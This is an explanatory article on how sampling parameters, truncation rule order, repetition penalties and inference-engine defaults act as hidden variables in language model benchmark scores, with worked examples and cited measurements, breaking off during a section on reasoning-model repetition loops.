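# Sampling parameters and decoding defaults as hidden variables in language model evaluation

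## How a language model chooses each token, and who sets the controls

The same language model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can produce different scores on the same test under different decoding settings. These settings control how software turns the model's output into text: a temperature, rules for discarding unlikely words, penalties on repetition, a cap on output length and, for some models, an effort level. They are separate from the weights, and whoever runs the model can change them. Any setting left unchanged keeps the software's default value.

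The rule a system uses to discard unlikely words can matter a lot at one temperature and hardly at all at another. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, ran the model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects on GitHub. At temperature 2, the agent resolved 62 issues with a rule called top-nσ and none with the older rule top-p. At temperature 1, it resolved 56 with top-nσ and 54 with top-p. Temperature 2 is far above the usual defaults, which La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts between 0.6 and 1.0. A reader who knows only the rule or only the temperature cannot tell whether the choice of rule made a large difference.

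### From context to token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 of them. The model takes in a context (the prompt plus whatever text it has produced so far) and puts out one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

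$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. The loop stops when the token it picks is a special end marker, or when the response reaches the maximum output tokens, the cap on its length. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

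$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model only computes the logits. Ordinary code in an inference engine, the software that runs the model, then chooses the token. Examples of inference engines are vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. This is why two people can run identical weights and get text with different characteristics.

Each chosen token also becomes context for every later one, so a bad token does damage beyond its own position. In a coding agent, for example, a single stray character can make a shell command invalid. In runs by Roush and colleagues at temperature 1.5, agents produced an average of 6.6 malformed commands per task with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ.

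Always taking the most probable token can produce repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues saw this when they tried a similar method with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They gave it the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation, and the model wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced an incoherent passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attribute this to what they call the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but that together carry too much of the probability. Even if the tail holds only 1% of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of including at least one token from it.

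The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it and set every control. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and callers can adjust only the controls exposed by the developer's API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model). Reasoning models, which can be open-weight or closed, write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This working can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The model generates them in the same loop and under the same settings as the answer, even though the user may never see them. Many reasoning models also accept a reasoning effort level, which controls how much of this working they do.

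### Temperature and the truncation rules

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as the model produced them. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the top choices, while raising it narrows the gaps and moves probability into the tail. The same distribution can be computed without logits by raising each $T=1$ probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

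Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the limit of this formula as the temperature goes to zero. The probability of token $i$ relative to the top token is $e^{(z_i - z_{\max})/T}$. The exponent is negative for every token except the top one, so as $T$ shrinks, the ratio falls towards zero and the top token's probability approaches one, barring exact ties. Setting $T$ to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so engines handle it as a special case. According to its documentation, vLLM switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001. The llama.cpp code in *llama sampler* discards everything but the highest logit when the temperature is zero or less. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from token selection, but it is prone to repetition loops.

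Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable but never removes any. Top-k, top-p and min-p remove the least likely tokens before sampling.

Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. It is simple, but $k$ stays the same regardless of the model's confidence. As Holtzman and colleagues point out, some contexts have hundreds of reasonable next words and others have one, so a small $k$ makes the text bland when there are many reasonable words, and a large $k$ includes unreasonable ones when there are few.

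Top-p was their remedy, under the name nucleus sampling. It sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $C$ whose total reaches a threshold $P$:

$$\sum_{i \in C} p_i \ge P$$

The set shrinks when the model is confident and grows when it isn't.

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's:

$$p_i \ge m \cdot \max_j p_j$$

OpenRouter's *Parameters* explains that when $m$ is 0.1, min-p keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Whichever rule applies, the engine rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and draws a token from them. Setting top-k to 0, top-p to 1 or min-p to 0 turns off that rule.

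In a made-up step with only five possible tokens, A to E have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-k with $k=2$ keeps A and B, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p at 0.95 keeps four tokens, because the first three add up to only 0.90. Min-p at 0.1 sets a threshold of 0.05 and also keeps four. These results assume a temperature of 1, and other temperatures complicate the calculation.

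### The order of the steps

Temperature changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p use to filter tokens, so the order of these steps matters. Suppose a user asks for temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. According to Unsloth's *QwQ-32B*, a guide from a company that repackages open-weight models, the developer Qwen recommends these values for its reasoning model QwQ-32B.

If the engine applies temperature first, the five probabilities become about 0.67, 0.21, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. The first three add up to 0.97, so top-p keeps three tokens. If the engine applies top-p first, it uses the original probabilities and keeps four tokens, and temperature then sharpens the probabilities of those four.

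| Token | Original | After temperature 0.6 | Final, temperature first | Final, top-p first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With identical settings, token D is impossible in one engine and has about a 2.5% chance in the other. Over a hundred steps with these same probabilities, the second engine would have a 92% chance of picking D at least once.

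The effect of the order reverses at temperature 1. Below 1, applying temperature first sharpens the distribution, so top-p keeps a smaller set. Above 1, it flattens the distribution, so top-p keeps a larger set. At temperature 1.5, for example, the five probabilities become roughly 0.40, 0.25, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.06, and top-p 0.95 keeps all five tokens, whereas it keeps four if applied before temperature. Min-p behaves the same way. At temperature 0.6, a min-p of 0.05 keeps three tokens if temperature is applied first and all five if it is applied last. The order doesn't affect top-k on its own, because dividing every logit by the same number never changes their ranking. At exactly temperature 1, the order doesn't matter because the division changes nothing.

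Engines differ in the order in which they apply these steps. vLLM's documented order is penalties, temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p, and then the draw. The code of an older release, vLLM 0.9.1, runs temperature and the three truncation rules in the same sequence. vLLM also applies the penalties before the greedy choice, so they can change the output even at temperature zero. Roush and colleagues report that SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers library also put temperature before truncation. mistral.rs does too, but its page *Sampling parameters* puts the penalties last.

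llama.cpp does the reverse. In Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for llama.cpp's server program, the default sequence is penalties, DRY (another guard against repetition), top-nσ, top-k, typical-p, top-p, min-p, XTC and finally temperature. Several of these are off unless the user turns them on. What matters here is that temperature comes last, after all the cutting.

Unlike some other sampling steps, min-p is on by default in llama.cpp, but published guides disagree about its value. Unsloth warns in its guide that the default is 0.1. The Debian manual and the commit message that introduced min-p to llama.cpp both give 0.05, as does La Rosa, who ran most of the experiments in that study through llama.cpp. The correct value is 0.05, and the 0.1 may come from rounding it to one decimal place. Someone who sets only temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in llama.cpp therefore gets a min-p filter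 as well.

Users can also change the order of the samplers, which can have unintended effects. Unsloth advises people who run QwQ-32B with a repetition penalty in llama.cpp to supply a new order that applies temperature earlier, because otherwise the model may generate endlessly. Its recommended list has no entry for penalties. According to La Rosa, the llama.cpp server runs only the samplers listed in the request. If the same holds for the command-line option that Unsloth uses, the recommended list would turn the repetition penalty off.

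At ordinary temperatures the order of the steps seldom shows up in a score. La Rosa tested it directly, running top-p and min-p both ways on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) and MMLU-Pro (a ten-option multiple-choice exam). On the seven models in the main experiment, reversing the order moved accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B with top-p is a good example:

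| Temperature | MMLU-Pro accuracy, temperature first | MMLU-Pro accuracy, top-p first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| 1.3 | 16.0% | 37.5% |

The gap of nearly 22 points in the last row fits the arithmetic above. A temperature of 1.3 flattens the distribution, so top-p removes fewer tokens if it runs after temperature scaling.

The one exception at low temperature is Hermes-3-8B, a different post-training of the same base model. At temperature 0.7, it scored 54.7% on MMLU-Pro with top-p applied first and 41.3% with temperature applied first. This 13-point gap at a normal setting is probably mostly luck. Below temperature 1, applying top-p first keeps at least as many tokens as applying it second, and fewer than not using it at all. The score with top-p first should therefore be close to the scores for those two alternatives, which were 41.3% and 42.7% respectively.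 The test used 50 questions with three attempts each, and La Rosa made dozens of such comparisons on Hermes-3 and two other models, so an outlier of this size is not very surprising.

The order of applying temperature and selecting tokens matters a great deal at temperatures far above 1. Roush and colleagues counted how many tokens each selection rule kept at each step. With temperature applied first, top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000, most of the vocabulary, at temperature 2. The median for min-p 0.1 rose from 1 to 14. They then selected the tokens at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature afterwards, as llama.cpp does. On LongProc, a test of long structured output scored by fixed rules, this raised the score for top-p 0.95 from 1% to 25% at temperature 1.5, and for min-p 0.1 from 15% to 25% at temperature 2. llama.cpp's default chain of filters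 scored 22% with temperature last and 8% with temperature first.

### Who sets the values

Several parties stand between a model's weights and a published score, and each can set or change a decoding setting.

The developer trains the model and usually recommends sampling parameter values for it. The inference engine has its own defaults and, as described above, its own order of operations. Many people don't run an engine themselves but pay a host, a company that runs the model and sells access to it through an API. The host chooses and configures the engine. A router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several hosts. The evaluation harness is the program that sends the benchmark questions, collects the responses and scores them.

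Many hosts can offer the same popular open-weight model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied the market in the last quarter of 2025 as seen from AI Ping, a routing service where several of them work. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Latency, throughput, context length and error handling varied between hosts under the same model name. The researchers also warn that hosts may quantize or fine-tune a model, add safety layers, rewrite prompts, change decoding defaults or send requests to a related variant. They did not measure how often any of these happens, so the warning is a reason to check a host, not evidence that a particular host makes these changes.

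OpenRouter states that it fills in listed values for certain settings when the caller omits them. A request sent without a temperature may therefore have one by the time it reaches the host. If the router forwards that value explicitly, the host cannot tell it from one the caller chose, and may not apply a developer's recommended value that it would have used had the temperature been left blank.

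The harness affects scores in a different way, by determining what counts as an answer. La Rosa gives an example in which Qwen3-8B ended its working with the letter J in bold. The parser looked for a letter in parentheses, found none, and marked the response wrong. Of 26 checked responses from which the parser extracted nothing, 15 contained a clear answer in a format it didn't recognize. Decoding settings and harness rules can also interact. A high temperature turned some responses into noise. On GSM8K, the parser would often find a number in the noise and record it as a wrong answer, while on MMLU-Pro such noise usually counted as no answer. Both score zero, but anyone investigating why accuracy fell would see mostly wrong answers from this noise on GSM8K and mostly missing answers on MMLU-Pro.

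### Scores and hidden variables

Most of the scores at issue are capability scores or refusal rates. A capability score is the share of tasks that a model gets right, such as answering questions, fixing bugs or completing proofs. A refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Evaluators usually measure it on harmful requests, where a higher rate is better, but a high rate on harmless requests is a fault. They usually identify refusals with a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

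Both numbers describe the text that came out of the loop, and at any temperature above zero that text is a random draw. For example, a model given a harmful prompt might assign probability 0.6 to a first token that opens a refusal and 0.4 to one that opens a helpful reply. If the rest of the response always follows the opening, the model refuses every time under greedy decoding, 60% of the time at temperature 1, and about 66% of the time at temperature 0.6. All three rates are correct measurements of the same weights, so a model's refusal rate is incomplete without the decoding settings. Real responses don't always follow their opening, since a model can begin to comply and then stop, but the settings still matter. A single greedy run can also hide a substantial probability of complying.

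Incomplete phrases of this kind are common, and they create hidden variables, which are settings that affect a result and are neither fixed nor reported. Readers can allow for a reported setting even when it varies. A setting that researchers fix across every model they compare can't explain why their runs differ, although it may still favour some models. It also becomes a problem again when a reader compares the scores with those from a paper that fixed it at a different value.

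Two papers can both report "temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95" and still sample differently if one used vLLM and the other llama.cpp. The engines apply sampling operations in different orders, and one enables min-p by default. Neither difference appears in the reported settings. The resulting error is probably small at temperature 0.6 but might not be at 1.3. This is easy to avoid. La Rosa sent an explicit order with every request, named only the sampler under test so that the server's other defaults could not take effect, and saved the order with each response. Roush and colleagues ask that benchmark results for open-weight models list the full sampler configuration and its order.

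Two runs of a model can differ for reasons other than decoding settings. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes the logits before any decoding setting acts on them. In La Rosa's tests, going from 8 bits to 3 changed greedy accuracy by at most 5 points on models of 7 billion parameters or more, and lowered it by 7 and 9 points on two smaller ones. Floating-point drift can also change the output, even under greedy decoding. Computers round as they add, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the hardware handles at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the text.

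## Penalties on repeated words

Temperature and the truncation rules use only the logits of the current step, while a penalty also depends on the text so far. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so the model is less likely to use them again. The three common penalties have similar names but quite different effects.

### The three formulas

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the repetition penalty in *CTRL*, a paper presenting a language model of the same name. They wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its repetition. A well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability, but it also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. They therefore decoded greedily after dividing the logit of every token the model had already generated by a factor $\theta$. A factor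 of 1 turns the penalty off, and they found that about 1.2 worked well.

Dividing only works for positive logits. If a token's logit is −2, dividing by 1.2 gives −1.67, which makes the token more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the fix to a 2019 bug report for the Transformers library. The corrected rule divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones, and most engines now use it:

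$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ z_i \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The presence penalty and the frequency penalty subtract instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives them in a single formula, where $c_i$ is the number of times token $i$ has appeared:

$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha \cdot c_i - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[c_i > 0]$$

The frequency penalty $\alpha$ grows with every appearance. The presence penalty $\beta$ applies in full after the first appearance and never grows. Zero turns either one off. For a token whose logit would otherwise be 10, the three penalties give these results:

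| Penalty | Seen once | Seen 3 times | Seen 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| Presence penalty 1.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Frequency penalty 0.3 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 1.0 |

Temperature changes the effect of a subtractive penalty. At temperature 1, a presence penalty of 1.5 divides a token's odds relative to any unseen token by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. vLLM subtracts the penalty before it divides by the temperature, so at temperature 0.7 the same penalty divides the odds by $e^{1.5/0.7}$, or about 8.5.

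### Which tokens count as seen

Keskar and colleagues penalized only tokens that the model had generated. Transformers and vLLM also count prompt tokens when they apply the repetition penalty, although vLLM counts only generated tokens for the presence and frequency penalties. On benchmarks, the repetition penalty therefore applies to the numbers in a maths question, or the answer letters in a multiple-choice one, before the model has written anything.

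Engines also differ in how much of the preceding text the penalty covers. Transformers and vLLM apply it to tokens from the whole text. llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, and Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives the same default. At the start of a response, that window includes the end of the prompt. With a short window, a token stops being penalized soon after its last use, but the penalty can miss a loop that repeats only after more than 64 tokens.

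Users of llama.cpp can set the window to −1, which its documentation describes as the full context. Hollows found that the code turned −1 into 0, which silently disabled the penalty, and reported the bug.

### Why the same factor acts differently on each model

Suppose the top token has a logit of 10 and has already appeared, and an unseen rival has a logit of 9.5. A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the top token to 9.09, so greedy decoding picks the rival. For a seen top token with a positive logit and an unseen runner-up, the choice flips whenever the gap $g$ between them is small enough:

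$$g < z_{\text{top}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

In this example, the gap is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.91. Hollows checked the condition on nearly 49,000 tokens of code from the model StarCoder2-7B, and the condition predicted the flips almost perfectly.

The trouble is that the condition depends on $z_{\text{top}}$, and the absolute level of a logit has no meaning. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same number, so every probability stays the same. The repetition penalty, however, depends on how far each logit is from zero. The rows below all describe the same two tokens with the same probabilities before the penalty of 1.1:

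| Constant added | Seen token | Rival | Seen token after penalty | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 20 | 19.5 | 18.18 | Rival |
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.09 | Rival |
| −8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.82 | Seen token |
| −12 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.2 | Seen token |
| −20 | −10 | −10.5 | −11 | Rival |

A presence penalty of 1 would pick the rival in every row, because subtraction doesn't depend on the level.

Training does not fix this level, and it varies widely between models. Hollows measured the typical logit of the top token at about 13 for GPT-2 Large and 25 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If the top token has already appeared, a penalty factor of 1.1 therefore lowers its logit by typically 1.2 on the first model and 2.3 on the second. This divides its odds against a token that has not yet appeared by about 3.4 and 9.5, respectively.

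Hollows also ran five models twice each with greedy decoding, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs were identical without a penalty and with a presence penalty of 1. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, 58% to 96% of the tokens differed. These percentages exaggerate how often the penalty changes an individual choice, because texts stay different once they diverge. But on four of the five models, the first divergence usually came within about ten tokens.

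Nobody shifts a model's logits between runs, so this doesn't make a single model's scores unstable. It matters when evaluators compare models, because the same penalty of 1.1 suppresses repetition much more in some models than in others.

The same penalty setting can have different effects even within one library. Transformers applies the penalty to raw logits in greedy decoding and sampling. In beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel, it first converts the logits to log-probabilities. These are never positive and don't change when all the logits shift by the same amount, so the penalty no longer depends on the logits' overall level. It is also much weaker than in greedy decoding or sampling at the same penalty factor.

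### Arithmetic, code and other text that has to repeat

A penalized word in ordinary prose often has a synonym, but a number or variable name doesn't. If a model calculates that a box holds 36 pens and must repeat the figure two lines later, "36" is the only correct continuation, and the penalty favours any plausible number that hasn't appeared yet. When a model's top logits are around 25, a penalty factor of 1.1 is enough to make an unpenalized wrong digit with 10% probability more likely than the right one with 90%.

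A repetition penalty can move a wrong digit above the correct one only if the wrong digit has not yet appeared. If both have appeared and both logits are positive, the engine divides them by the same factor and their order stays the same. The penalty can cause errors at many points in a chain of thought, because the reasoning repeats the same quantities, and one wrong number can affect every later step.

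Structured formats have the same problem with punctuation. JSON, for example, is a data format that requires many quotation marks, commas and brackets. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON to fit 200 real-world specifications. With no penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 came from specifications with no required fields, which need little punctuation. With llama.cpp, 29% of outputs were valid at 1.3, and this fell to 12% with its default 64-token window. Hollows explains that the short window concentrates the penalty on the most recent punctuation, which JSON will soon require again. A short window also leaves more rivals unseen, which probably makes flips more common.

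A penalty factor of 1.1 barely affected the JSON but hurt programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the same model solved 59% without a penalty and 47% with a factor of 1.1.

The damage seems to come from discouraging repetition in text that needs it, whichever formula is used. Hollows tested whether the odd formula was responsible by applying the penalty to log-probabilities, as beam search does, and raising the factor until it suppressed repetition about as much as the usual version. Where the two versions did suppress repetition equally, they scored equally on HumanEval. A presence penalty has the advantage of meaning the same thing on every model, but this result gives no reason to think it is harmless in code.

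Unsloth saw similar damage in QwQ-32B, for which Qwen recommends a repetition penalty of 1.0. Running in llama.cpp with a penalty of 1.1, the model wrote a simple game whose code looked right but used an undefined variable. At 1.5, the code wasn't even valid Python. Unsloth got a working game at 1.1 by changing the sampler order, and blamed the default order for the failure. But the custom order may simply have turned the penalty off, as explained earlier. Each result is a single program, so it is more an example than a measurement.

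### A default penalty in Ollama

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, show what happens when an evaluator doesn't know that a penalty is on. They compared five inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Transformers as a reference. They ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

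They kept everything else as equal as they could, with nominally identical decoding settings. Every run used greedy decoding, 16-bit weights and one request at a time on the same type of GPU. They formatted the prompts themselves so that the engines wouldn't do it differently, capped output at 2,048 tokens for standard models and 32,768 for reasoning models, and averaged over twelve random seeds.

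Most GSM8K scores were close, with Ollama the main exception:

| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 84.23% | 90.83% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 84.15% | 90.45% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 84.23% | 90.45% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 83.85% | 90.47% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 84.53% | 90.45% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 74.30% | 90.75% |

Ollama builds on llama.cpp, so a gap of 16 points between those two on the DeepSeek model is hard to put down to arithmetic. Pape and colleagues found two hidden defaults. Ollama 0.13.5, the version they tested, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 unless told otherwise, even under greedy decoding. Ollama also added a start token, a special marker for the beginning of a text, to prompts that the researchers had already formatted. They then corrected each of these separately:

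| Ollama on GSM8K | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 61.87% | 74.30% | 90.75% |
| Penalty set to 1.0 | 73.54% (+11.67) | 75.97% (+1.67) | 90.75% (0.00) |
| Added start token removed | 69.22% (+7.35) | 82.64% (+8.34) | not applicable |
| Transformers reference | 78.47% | 84.23% | 90.83% |

On the DeepSeek model, the penalty was the larger problem. Turning it off gained about 154 correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The two gains add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so either they overlap or fixing both would overshoot the reference. On Llama, the start token accounts for most of the gap. This token is part of the prompt, not a decoding setting. LMDeploy also added one, and removing it there raised the DeepSeek model's score from 73.54% to 78.24%, which made up LMDeploy's entire shortfall.

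The smaller gains are less certain. Turning off the penalty raised Llama's GSM8K score by 1.67 points. That is not far above the change of about 1 point from altering how Ollama reuses earlier computations, which affects only rounding. On 198 GPQA questions, turning off the penalty raised Llama's score by 2.02 points (a net gain of four answers) and the DeepSeek model's by 1.52 points (three answers). The same rounding change moved the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points.

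It isn't clear why Qwen3 4B lost nothing. Its preferred tokens may have been so probable that the penalty changed few answers, or Ollama may never have applied the penalty to it. Ollama's *Commit graph* (2026) lists a change on 1 March 2026 that added settings based on earlier tokens to Ollama's own runner, and another nine days later that reversed it. This suggests that the runner lacked those settings when Pape and colleagues tested version 0.13.5. If Qwen3 4B used that runner, a penalty of 1.1 would have had no effect. But Pape and colleagues report that some individual answers changed even though the total didn't, which is easier to explain if the penalty was active.

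Ollama has since changed the default repetition penalty to 1.0, which disables it, according to its *Modelfile Reference* as of late November 2026. Ollama had reached version 0.40.17 by then, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Hollows still gave the default as 1.1 in July, so the change may be recent. Scores from older versions still circulate, and a reader can't tell from "we ran the model in Ollama" which default applied. Even on a current version, a packaged model can set its own penalty in the file that defines it.

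### The case for penalties

Some models are prone to repetition. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the developer's guide to its Qwen3 models, suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce it, and its example for Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off uses 1.5. The guide warns that higher values may occasionally cause language mixing and slightly lower performance. The formula would lead one to expect language mixing, because once a model has used the common English words for a topic, the penalty applies to those words but not yet to their Chinese equivalents.

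Qwen's choice of the presence penalty makes sense for long responses, because the penalty doesn't increase each time a token is repeated and doesn't depend on the level of the logits. The right value is less settled. A user noticed that Qwen recommended two different presence penalties for the same mode of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 1.5 in one section of the model's page and 2.0 in another, with different top-p and top-k values as well. Qwen later made the two sections agree.

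Leaving out a recommended penalty can also make a model repeat itself. In March 2026, Ollama released a fix for Qwen 3.5 models that repeated themselves "due to no presence penalty", according to PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models* (2026). An evaluator who turned off every penalty for a clean comparison could therefore make some models look worse than they are.

The other two penalties have performed poorly on long reasoning. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) tested each at a range of strengths on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, using GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition with up to 24,000 tokens per response. The repetition penalty helped a little, but at low temperatures up to about 4% of responses still fell into repetition loops.

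The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values, probably because it does not adjust for length. At a penalty of 0.3, a token that has appeared 50 times has its logit reduced by 15, which divides its odds relative to a token that has not appeared by more than three million. Over thousands of tokens, this effectively bans commas, digits and other common tokens. In one response, QwQ-32B repeated a token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that.

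Ginart and colleagues propose penalizing repeated sequences instead of single tokens. Their method looks for matches within the last 512 tokens and penalizes a token more when it would extend a long, recent match. A number can reappear in a new calculation with little penalty, while copying a whole passage becomes steadily harder. In their tests, the method almost eliminated loops, even with greedy decoding, and left benchmark scores unchanged. They chose its strength after trying three values, and they expect it to do worse when the user asks for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" a hundred times.

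## Greedy decoding and repetition loops in reasoning models

Many evaluators use greedy decoding, which makes reasoning models especially prone to repetition loops. In these loops, a response repeats the same passage until it reaches the length cap, often without giving an answer. Penalizing repeated tokens can suppress the loops, but it doesn't show why a model that can solve competition mathematics would start one.

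### The return of an old problem

Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, described earlier, made repetition loops widely known. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and as developers improved the data for instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Severe looping returned with reasoning models. These models learn from chains of thought, which often restate the problem, check earlier steps and backtrack, so their training text regularly returns to what it has already covered.

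Developers noticed repetition loops early. DeepSeek lists endless repetition among the faults of R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that preceded R1. For the R1 models, it recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and it explicitly applies this advice to benchmarking. Qwen tells users of its Qwen3 models in thinking mode "DO NOT use greedy decoding", because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a copy of the model's documentation, repeats the warning.

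DeepSeek recommends a higher temperature, 1.0, for its newer V4 Pro model, according to Together AI, which hosts the model. Together AI says lower temperatures can "collapse the reasoning trace" and make answers worse.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues measured how often loops occur, which the warnings leave out. They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

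Every reasoning model looped under greedy decoding, but at very different rates:

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

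Greedy responses to the same problem are often nearly identical, so these rates depend mainly on 60 problems, not 1,200 independent responses. The difference between the two Phi-4 models is therefore too small to mean much, but the difference between OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B is large.

That second comparison is the most informative. The OpenThinker3 models were made by distillation, which trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, here QwQ-32B. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the loops come largely from errors in what the student learned.

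Two other patterns support this. Within each family, smaller models looped more, and most models looped more on harder problems. The researchers measured difficulty by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared greedy loops on the easiest and hardest thirds of the problems. Only the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then looped while announcing it, with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

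The criterion is strict and probably misses some loops. A passage of more than 1,500 tokens can't occur 20 times in 30,000 tokens, and a model can repeat the same reasoning in different words. Raising the threshold to 60 occurrences lowered the rate for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation from 37% to 22%, but most other rates changed much less.

Instruction-tuned models without long reasoning generally looped less. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped, even though the researchers lowered the threshold for counting a loop to 10 occurrences for these shorter responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did loop, but less than DeepSeek's Llama-based reasoning model.

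### When the next step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors cause loops. One starts with a choice between a step that makes progress, such as the next line of a proof, and an easy step that goes back, such as restating a known fact.

Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of problem, each with its own correct next step, $a_1$ to $a_n$. In the training text, the correct step follows with probability $1-p$, and the same easy step $a_0$ follows with probability $p$. A student that can't tell the kinds of problem apart has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. Training rewards it for matching the average frequency of each step. The easy step appears everywhere, while each correct step appears in only one kind of problem, so the student learns:

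$$q(a_0) = p, \qquad q(a_i) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever $p > (1-p)/n$ (Proposition 1 in the paper). If $p$ is 0.3, three kinds of problem are enough, even though the training text takes the correct step 70% of the time. The easy step leads back to the same choice, so greedy decoding can pick it again.

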